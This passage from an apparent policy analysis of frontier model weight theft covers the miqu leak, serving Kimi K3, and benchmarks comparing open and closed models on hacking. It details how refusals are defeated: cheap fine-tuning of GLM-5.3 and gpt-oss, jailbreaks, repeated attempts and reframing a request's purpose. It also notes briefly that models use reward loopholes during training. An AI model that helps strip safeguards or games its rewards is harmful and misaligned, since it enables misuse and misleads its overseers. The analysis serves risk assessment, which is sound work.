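In a similar case, a user called Miqu Dev posted miqu, a model with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reported. Within days, it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in users' tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained that a customer's employee had leaked a quantised copy of an old Mistral model. Mistral had made that model by retraining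 Meta's Llama 2, so anyone who could run Llama 2 could run miqu.

In *miqu 70b*, a note of under 500 bytes, the leaker miqudev also gave the prompt format, told users not to change the settings that encode each token's position, and listed the two sampling settings that had worked in testing.

The file came in a compressed 5-bit form. A user called 152334H converted it back to ordinary 16-bit numbers, and the result ran on the standard code for Llama models, with output that roughly matched the leaked file's. An earlier conversion by someone else had apparently got the shapes of some tensors wrong, and 152334H described the new ones as rotated "less wrongly". People can make such mistakes even with a familiar design, but this one caused little delay, and a scientist at JP Morgan was recommending the new version within days of the leak. The new version's perplexity was 2.6 on LAMBADA, a test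 of predicting the last word of a passage.

### An unusual design

Outsiders don't know whether the leading closed models are as conventional as Llama 2. If they are not, Kimi K3 is a better guide to the work involved.

Most of Kimi K3's layers use a new form of attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier text. Ordinary attention stores some numbers for each token and never changes them. Kimi K3's version keeps one fixed-size block of numbers and overwrites it at every token, which saves memory on long texts. But software for running models relied on the stored numbers not changing. LMSYS (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a free program that does the same job as vLLM, had to rebuild several features that ordinary attention provides without extra work. None of the existing fast routines for mixture-of-experts models worked either, partly because Kimi K3 uses a different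 activation function.

The hardest problem was prefix caching, according to vLLM (2026), a preview published a few days before the weights. Prefix caching means reusing earlier calculations when a new request starts with the same text as an old one. Agents depend on it because each step usually resends the whole conversation so far. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, then without caching the chips process 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, about 5 million in all. With caching they process 100,000.

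To reuse a calculation in Kimi K3, the software needs a copy of the overwritten numbers from exactly the right point in the text. Copies are large, so it can't keep one for every point. The old design kept them only at the ends of blocks several thousand tokens long, so a request could share almost all its text with an earlier one and still be unable to reuse the saved calculations. vLLM's developers changed the core of their program so that it could save and find copies partway through a block. They still had the feature off by default when the weights came out, because the design was changing.

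The vLLM team had help from Moonshot, which wrote the first version of the integration, contributed to the caching and supplied a fast routine for the new attention mechanism. Engineers at Nvidia and AMD wrote routines for their own chips, and selected companies tested the software before release. The vLLM team also persuaded Moonshot to announce the model before publishing the weights, so that the programmers would have time to work on a finished model. A thief without the code would have to do all of this work without that help.

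Much of this work was about speed, though. vLLM used a slower routine until the developers wrote a fast one for 4-bit weights with the new activation function. Several of the later refinements that the vLLM team measured cut the total delay by 6 to 10% each. Someone who wants a few hundred answers can do without these speedups, but it is hard to run agents without caching.

A small company's experience suggests that outsiders can get a model running quickly once the code for it exists. Umans, which sells access to open models, had no briefing from Moonshot, yet *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports that it was serving Kimi K3 the same day the weights came out. The company credits SGLang and vLLM, which had released support for the model that day. This is therefore good evidence about a thief who has both the weights and working code, but weak evidence about one who has only the weights.

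Umans also needed about a week of measurements to settle on a good setup. On sixteen B200 chips, its first arrangement could safely run only two agents at once. With four, it ran short of memory and stalled. With SGLang and a different way of dividing the model, the same chips had room for roughly 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens. Speculative decoding, though very useful to a single user, cut total output by 27% when eight agents were running. A thief without this kind of experience might therefore need many more chips than the minimum.

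### Checking that the copy works properly

A copy can run and still be worse than the original. The best example of guarding against this comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished assessing the model on 8 July and published its assessment on 17 July.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. It used an 8-bit version because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. To check for mistakes, it repeated two tests, one on graduate-level science and one on competition maths, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores.

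They also found that scores on the three maths benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower without a custom prompt from Z.ai. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. This modest drop may be typical of what a thief would lose by guessing at details.

The three weeks covered nine capability benchmarks as well as tests of security and safeguards, so getting the model to run must have taken less time. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, is further evidence that copies work well when someone other than the developer runs them. Irregular ran Kimi K3 itself, and the model completed a multi-stage attack scenario, which takes long, coherent work.

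CAISI had the developer's settings and scores, which a thief might lack. But if the company sells access to the stolen model, the thief can ask the paid service the same questions and compare the answers. A thief with an unreleased model would have nothing to compare against without internal test results.

I expect hidden faults to do the most damage in tool use, which caused trouble even for people who had Moonshot's help. Baseten, which prepared Kimi K3 for its customers before release, had to contribute fixes to SGLang's handling of tool calls. After release, the vLLM project warned that Kimi K3 occasionally writes a tool call in a form that the software doesn't recognise, so the call comes back empty. If 2% of an agent's calls failed permanently, and any failure ruined the task, only 36% of tasks with 50 calls would succeed (0.98 to the 50th power). Retrying when a call comes back empty,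 as the project advises, should recover most of that loss.

### How much the harness adds

Thieves would also lack the developer's harness, but free ones exist for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenHack* (2026) describes a free set of agents and tools from the Dutch security firm Hadrian that runs inside ordinary coding agents. A useful harness can also start small. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, began its own with about 450 lines of instructions, according to its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026).

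People disagree about how much a good harness contributes. Provos, in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, calls the discovery of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) "an orchestration problem, not a frontier-model problem". Anthropic had presented such discoveries as the work of its restricted model Mythos Preview. Provos built a workflow on a free framework called IronCurtain and reproduced similar findings with commercially available models. The same harness worked with Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet and with the open-weight GLM 5.1, according to APNIC's version, *Finding zero days with any model* (2026). But a small distilled model could not run the workflow, so the "any model" in the title is an exaggeration.

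If Provos is right, a thief can do without the developer's harness, but may not need the stolen weights either.

eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports scores from two security companies, which suggest that the harness, the software built around a model, has a real but moderate effect. Semgrep tested models on a common website flaw that lets one user open another's records by changing an identifier. The score, F1, combines precision P (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall R (the share of real flaws found) as 2PR / (P + R). GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and Semgrep's purpose-built pipeline scored 53 to 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, against 35 for Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness. The second comparison changed both the model and the harness, so the gap does not measure the effect of the harness alone.

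The effect may also be shrinking. PentesterLab (2026) reports that the security company Winfunc used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in NGINX, a widely used web server. Winfunc's earlier harness had to spell out how to trace data through the code and check whether an attacker could reach a flaw. Newer models do much of that reasoning unaided, and Winfunc has been removing instructions.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview also kept a large lead over GLM-5.2 in a CAISI test that didn't use Anthropic's harness. CAISI's staff ran the models in a simple loop from Inspect, a public testing program, where a model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. On a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points and GLM-5.2 earned 21%. A better harness might have raised both scores, and CAISI suspects that its scores on one software benchmark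 tend to be lower than other testers' because of differences in scaffolding, prompts and token budgets.

### Whether AI can supply the skill

Thieves would still need engineers who can rebuild the software, though coding agents might now do some of that work. There seems to be no published test of agents reconstructing an unknown architecture from weights, so the evidence is indirect.

For a thief who has the developer's code, the most relevant test is probably PortBench, a CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language and hidden tests check the result. Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. Moving a developer's software to other chips is a similar job, though much larger. For a thief who stole a base model and has to do the post-training, PostTrainBench is more relevant. It has an agent fine-tune four language models and scores them on seven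 benchmarks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. A thief would apparently lose little by using a free agent for post-training, though these percentages are not chances of success.

Reconstructing an architecture without the code is harder, because the agent has no working program to copy. It could still measure perplexity to see whether each change was an improvement, and agents tend to do better when they can check their own progress. I would guess that this shortens the work a good deal for a design made of familiar parts, but probably much less if the developer has invented something outsiders haven't seen.

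Once a slow but correct copy of a frontier model is running, the thief can also use it to write the fast routines and the caching, because the model is a strong programmer. Refusal training would be unlikely to prevent this, since requests to speed up software look harmless.

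## Safeguards and post-training in a stolen copy

A stolen model keeps some of its safeguards, though people who worry about theft often say it has none. Developers protect a model both in the service around it and in the weights themselves, and a thief takes only the weights.

### Which safeguards a thief gets

The classifiers, monitoring and account bans stay on the developer's machines, so refusal training is the only safeguard that remains in a stolen copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly notes that, for published models, the first three require control over access, and that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training.

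GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, had both kinds of safeguard. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work, and had also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anthropic's researchers nevertheless wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". These claims conflict less than they seem to, because someone who downloads the weights can omit the screening and monitoring, leaving only the refusal training. The same would be true for someone who stole a closed model's weights.

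One of CAISI's tests came close to reproducing a thief's position. When CAISI measured the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the system-level safeguards were off but the refusal training was still in place. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points for attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine in that test, so its unaltered refusal training did not stop it from building attacks on a widely used program. The benchmark does not give a criminal reason for the request, though, and the model might have refused more often if it had.

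Monitoring also deters people who never get caught. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, compares using a frontier model to hiding in a panopticon, because the company may later discover what a user did. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run privately. Stolen weights would give a thief the same privacy with a better model.

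### What an untouched copy refuses

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 show how much refusals depend on the request. In one test, the model refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around refusals. With the most effective one, the model still refused most requests, and its answers often became less detailed.

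In another test, CAISI had GLM-5.2 build working attacks on ten known flaws, with up to 300 messages for each. It never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when the user states no malicious aim. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI graded only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, so some answers may have been wrong.

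In a starker result from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A stolen copy of Claude might refuse less often, because customers reach Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's service, where other safeguards may add to the refusals. CAISI likewise tested the American models with their system-level safeguards on, so neither result shows how often the weights alone would refuse.

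Safeguards in other open-weight models also did little to prevent misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on attacks when CAISI and UK AISI tested the model together. UK AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few more attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

Repeated attempts are much easier with a private copy because nobody counts them. If a model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of twenty refusals in a row is only 12% (0.9 to the 20th power). Models probably refuse openly malicious requests more consistently, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

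The stated purpose of a request affects whether many models comply. Tech Against Terrorism, which runs a benchmark of terrorist misuse, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. When the stated purpose changed from causing harm to research and the technical content stayed the same, the models complied with 42% of requests instead of 17%. *Guardrails Under Test* reports these results as a lower bound because each question got only one attempt.

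A thief who left the weights unchanged would probably still get a lot of help, especially with hacking, where the same work is often legitimate. Refusal training gets in the way most when someone openly asks for something terrible.

### Removing the refusals

Nevo's claim that a thief can remove the refusals by fine-tuning has had good support for years. *Guardrails Under Test* describes two early results. In one, researchers used a paid fine-tuning service to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour with ten examples, for a few dollars. In the other, researchers spent less than $200 and used a single graphics card to cut the refusal rate of an open-weight model with 70 billion weights to about 1%. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have since fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically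 to disable their safeguards.

Removing refusal training costs little because the training mostly leaves the model's knowledge intact. It teaches the model to recognise certain requests and decline them, so someone who removes that behaviour doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry or programming.

The most careful early study is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI carried out before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI staff acted as a capable attacker and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good training software and perhaps a few million dollars for chips, but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and tried to improve its skill in biology and hacking.

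The extra training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it would not answer, but after the extra training it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

OpenAI still decided that the model was safe to publish. It compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, that threshold means giving real help to novices who want to make known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High capability.

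This result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but not about the theft of more capable models. gpt-oss passed because it wasn't capable enough to be dangerous even without its safeguards. A model above the threshold would presumably stay above it if someone removed its refusals.

Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 is newer and covers a much stronger model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Two of the three techniques need more control over a model than Anthropic gives its customers, but a thief would have that control. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a post by a blogger who usually argues for running models at home, reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of chip time, costing $4,400, to alter the weights. GLM-5.3 had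 refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests. Afterwards it refused 2 to 12%, and its performance on science questions did not drop. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and profits from keeping its own weights closed, so it has some stake in this result. But a high cost would have helped Z.ai, and there is no sign that it measured one.

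GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. If the cost of removing refusals rises in proportion to size, it would be about $16,000 for a model as large as Kimi K3 and $58,000 for one with ten trillion weights. This is only a rough guess, but even the larger figure is about two months' rent for the single server that Kimi K3 needs.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, a thief's model may lose quality. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models, and that models stripped of their safeguards can perform measurably worse than the originals. Tests using science questions might miss damage to performance on long tasks with many tool calls. Second, companies may have trained the refusals of their closed models more thoroughly than Z.ai did, which could raise the cost of removing them. However, no known defence has made refusals permanent. Casper and colleagues conclude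 that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make the work onerous.

### Why altering a model is harder than running it

Fine-tuning needs more memory than inference. In ordinary training, the chips hold each weight, a number for how it should change (the gradient), and usually two running averages of past changes. If each of these four numbers takes 16 bits, the memory is:

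memory = N × (16 + 16 + 16 + 16) / 8 = 8N bytes

Fine-tuning all of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 22.4 terabytes of memory, sixteen times the 1.4 terabytes that the 4-bit weights take up for inference. That would fill ten servers of eight chips each, at about $380 an hour, not counting working space. Cheaper kinds of fine-tuning leave the original weights alone and train a much smaller set of added numbers, which takes only somewhat more memory than inference.

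Training a stolen model also requires different software from running it. Programs such as vLLM only run a model forwards. Training needs code that works backwards through every layer, and for an unusual architecture somebody has to write and test that code.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much compute and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and has a commercial reason to see the risk that way, but the point is reasonable. It applies more strongly to a closed model, because nobody has published training code for it. But the cost estimates for GLM-5.3 are still in the thousands of dollars, even with the larger hardware included. For an organised group, finding someone with the skill is more likely to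 be the obstacle than paying for the chips.

### Removing the knowledge before training

A developer could also make sure the model never learns the dangerous material. Refusal training would then matter less, because a thief would have nothing to uncover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents about biological threats. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. Their filter first searched for suspicious terms, which flagged about 8% of documents. In some versions, a small model then reviewed part of the flagged text and put back what was harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

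They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when chance would be 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder version, where the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their general knowledge had not suffered.

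The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the biology text. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps of this kind of training, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the rival defences but did not affect the filtered models.

When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Another defence, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A thief with a good collection of texts could therefore make up for some of what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that where a search can find such passages, people could use it directly and would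 gain little from the model. That argument is less convincing for a frontier model, which might understand the text much better than the thief does.

The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. That was a lot compared with earlier experiments, but a state could use thousands of times as much computing. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many weights as these models. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues do not know whether such models need stricter filters.

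OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. Most likely, half the material was enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and found that filters work best when they remove a whole field of science, and work poorly against narrow topics and general habits such as toxicity.

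Hacking is harder to filter because it shares so much with ordinary programming. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade it announced in October 2026, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding, as *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reported. Moonshot also trained an unfiltered version. On the company's own test of attacks on real software flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of tasks and the filtered one solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The original Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Most of the improvement therefore remained despite the filter, presumably because the model had become a much better programmer.

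Developers of closed models have less reason to filter as strictly as Moonshot did. A company that plans to keep its weights private and expects its classifiers to block dangerous questions can leave the knowledge in the model for paying customers such as biologists and security firms. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but that none had given details of what they removed or how well it worked. A stolen closed model might therefore contain more dangerous knowledge than an open-weight model of equal ability.

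O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could train its model without the dangerous material and keep that material in a separate database, which the model could search only for trusted customers. A thief who took the weights but not the database would then have a model that didn't know the most dangerous facts. That would make theft less dangerous, at least in subjects like biology where the facts matter most.

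It is hard to tell how well any of this works against a determined thief. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of such defences as a major evidence gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that developers still rarely test their models under malicious fine-tuning, a test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### Whether a thief needs to know post-training

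Much of a modern model's ability comes from post-training, which few people know how to do well. A gang that steals the weights could therefore end up with a much worse model than the developer's customers have, depending on whether the stolen file was saved before or after post-training.

GLM-5.3 is good evidence that further training can make an existing model more capable. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the architecture, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The two models came out about two months apart. On an index that combines nine tests of useful work, the score rose from 53 to 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer, KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported a rise from 4.6 to 28.3, by Z.ai's own count. Its hacking scores also rose sharply.

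Z.ai's method shows how much work this takes. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Each task needs an environment, a simulated workspace such as a company's code and tools. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had agents build them. A separate grading agent checked that each task was solvable and scored the attempts. Z.ai counted a grader's verdicts only if the grader had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also had to stop the model from using loopholes to earn rewards without doing the task.

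Someone who stole GLM-5.3 would not need those environments and graders, because the weights already contain the results of training with them. The thief would only have to remove the refusals. The finished model is also probably easier to reach than the base model, since a developer copies it to every server that answers customers.

A thief who got only a base model would need something like Z.ai's programme to turn it into a good agent.

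The compute for this stage can be modest. DeepSeek reported in the journal *Nature* in 2025 that it spent $294,000 on chip time to turn its base model into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The base model had cost about $6 million. As with the final runs that Denain and Wu studied, the figure leaves out salaries and most of the experiments DeepSeek needed to work out its method. R1 is also an old model by now, and it did not have to learn the long agent tasks that Z.ai used in training. The figure is therefore better evidence that cost won't stop a thief than that the work is easy.

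A thief with a base model could use free AI agents to help post-train it. These agents can already do a fair amount of post-training on small models, as GLM-5.2 did on PostTrainBench. The thief could also train the base model on a free finished model's answers, a form of distillation. This should be enough to make it follow instructions, but the result might not be much better than the free model, in which case the thief would have gained little from stealing the base model.

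Thieves might also try to make a finished model better at causing harm, but OpenAI's study suggests that this is harder than removing its refusals. Besides removing the refusals, OpenAI's staff trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges with the company's best methods. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, every version scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which the extra hacking practice did little to fix. The model improved more in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because staff had trained it to search the web and use expert data.

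Z.ai later used the same general approach to greatly improve a model's hacking ability, but it had a larger and more varied set of tasks and started with a model that was already a strong agent. A criminal group is unlikely to manage that. A government with its own AI laboratory might, although it could get most of the benefit by using the stolen model as it is.

Skill is also less of a barrier than it looks because only one person needs it. Tse and colleagues warn that once somebody has altered an open-weight model, the altered version can spread to many users. The same would be true if a thief published a stolen model. Other users would then need only the chips to run it, or an account with someone who has them.

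## What theft adds to models anyone can download

Models that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, are easier to get and use than stolen ones. Free programs run them from the day they come out, and other users find and report their faults. Stealing a model is worth the trouble only if it can do something useful that the downloadable ones can't.

### The marginal-risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the standard account of this comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper about whether publishing weights is dangerous. They objected that many studies of misuse showed only that a model could help with something harmful, and did not check how much help a criminal could already get from a search engine or ordinary software. They proposed that anyone who claims a risk should first describe the threat, the danger that existed before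 the model and the defences already in place, then give evidence that the model adds to the danger and explain how hard the new danger would be to defend against. Few of the studies they reviewed did all this, and they concluded that the evidence was too thin to measure what published models add.

In the case of theft, published models are part of what the criminal already has:

added risk = P(harm with the stolen model) − P(harm with the best alternative)

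If a group has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack with a stolen model and an 8% chance with a free one, the theft adds two percentage points.

Sometimes the best alternative to stealing a model is buying access to it from its developer. A customer whose requests look innocent gets the same abilities as the thief, so stealing the weights would add only privacy and freedom from refusals.

Sceptics like Banerjee think the two probabilities are close because free models are only a few months behind. Whether they are right depends on how researchers measure the gap and which abilities the thief needs.

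### How researchers measure the lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between the release of the first closed model that did equally well and its own release. Deciding what counts as equally well is hard because no single test stays useful for long. Models get almost nothing right when a test is new, but soon get nearly everything right.

CAISI combines many tests using a method inspired by item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method gives each model an ability a and each task a difficulty d, and picks the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. On a scale like CAISI's, the chance that a model solves a task is:

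p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a) / 400))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds, so it solves the task 91% of the time. This scoring puts models from different years on one scale. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On hacking alone, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

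Epoch AI has a similar index of general ability. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models trailed the state of the art by three months on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a four-month lag for the period from January to late May 2026. It also found an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other, so the gap looks larger in points than in months.

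The conversion from points to months is rough. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Those scores put Kimi K2.6 between five and eight months behind, longer than the average lag. The margin of error on its score runs from 148 to 159, and a small error in the score can change the estimated lag by months.

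In July 2026, UK AISI compared open and closed models more directly by giving them the same hacking tasks. It used 70 short tasks at four levels, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

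UK AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

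| Who measured, and when | What they measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | The best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
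| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | The best available | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open and frontier models has no clear trend. UK AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months on hacking for models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests open models had caught up somewhat by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap widened slightly.

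Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open models trailed by about 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself. Another possible cause is that testers often run open models through outside companies whose copies may have small faults.

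Tests that have become too easy also hide the gap. On one set of maths problems in CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview scored 95%. On 285 hard security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

For a thief, the longer estimates are probably the better guide, since real targets are more like private tests than public ones. But a thief also has to pay for the work, and free models cost less to use, so stealing a better model makes little sense for work that a free one does reliably. A full run on one of UK AISI's networks used 100 million tokens, which at the developers' own prices cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

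### What an average lag hides

The gap can be much wider on the specific step an attacker needs. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's new model and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of their tests was ExploitBench, the benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine on which Mythos Preview had earned 57% of the points. For each of 41 real flaws, the model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

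In attacks of this kind, the model first has to make the program reach the faulty code, then make it crash, then read and write memory it should not touch, then take control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 markers along the way.

Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24% and more than half of Mythos Preview's score. But it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on 20 of them on average. An attack that only crashes the browser is of little use to somebody who wants to break into a computer, so the free model was nearly useless for this purpose.

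Kimi K3 failed all 41 attempts, but it may still be able to succeed. If its true success rate were 7%, it would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. Even then, the closed models would succeed about seven times as often as Kimi K3.

On The Last Ones the difference was smaller. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again:

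P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, two attempts give a 91% chance of at least one success. At 10% per attempt, it takes 22 attempts to reach 90%. If an attempt costs between $46 and $85, the range of UK AISI's prices for GLM-5.2 and Opus, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000 to $1,900, which a criminal could easily afford.

However, the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, each failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice the intruder and block the way in. Succeeding on the first or second attempt is therefore worth much more than the money saved on extra runs, and a better model would help most against well-defended targets.

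### How far GLM-5.3 closed the gap

The joint test was out of date within weeks. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained the model on hacking tasks in controlled environments. It wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave access only to selected security partners. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, as KIberblick reported.

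Z.ai's own scores show uneven progress. The closed model in each row is the best one with a figure from Z.ai or the press.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% (Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on Chrome's engine) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym (attacks built within six hours) | 39 | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |

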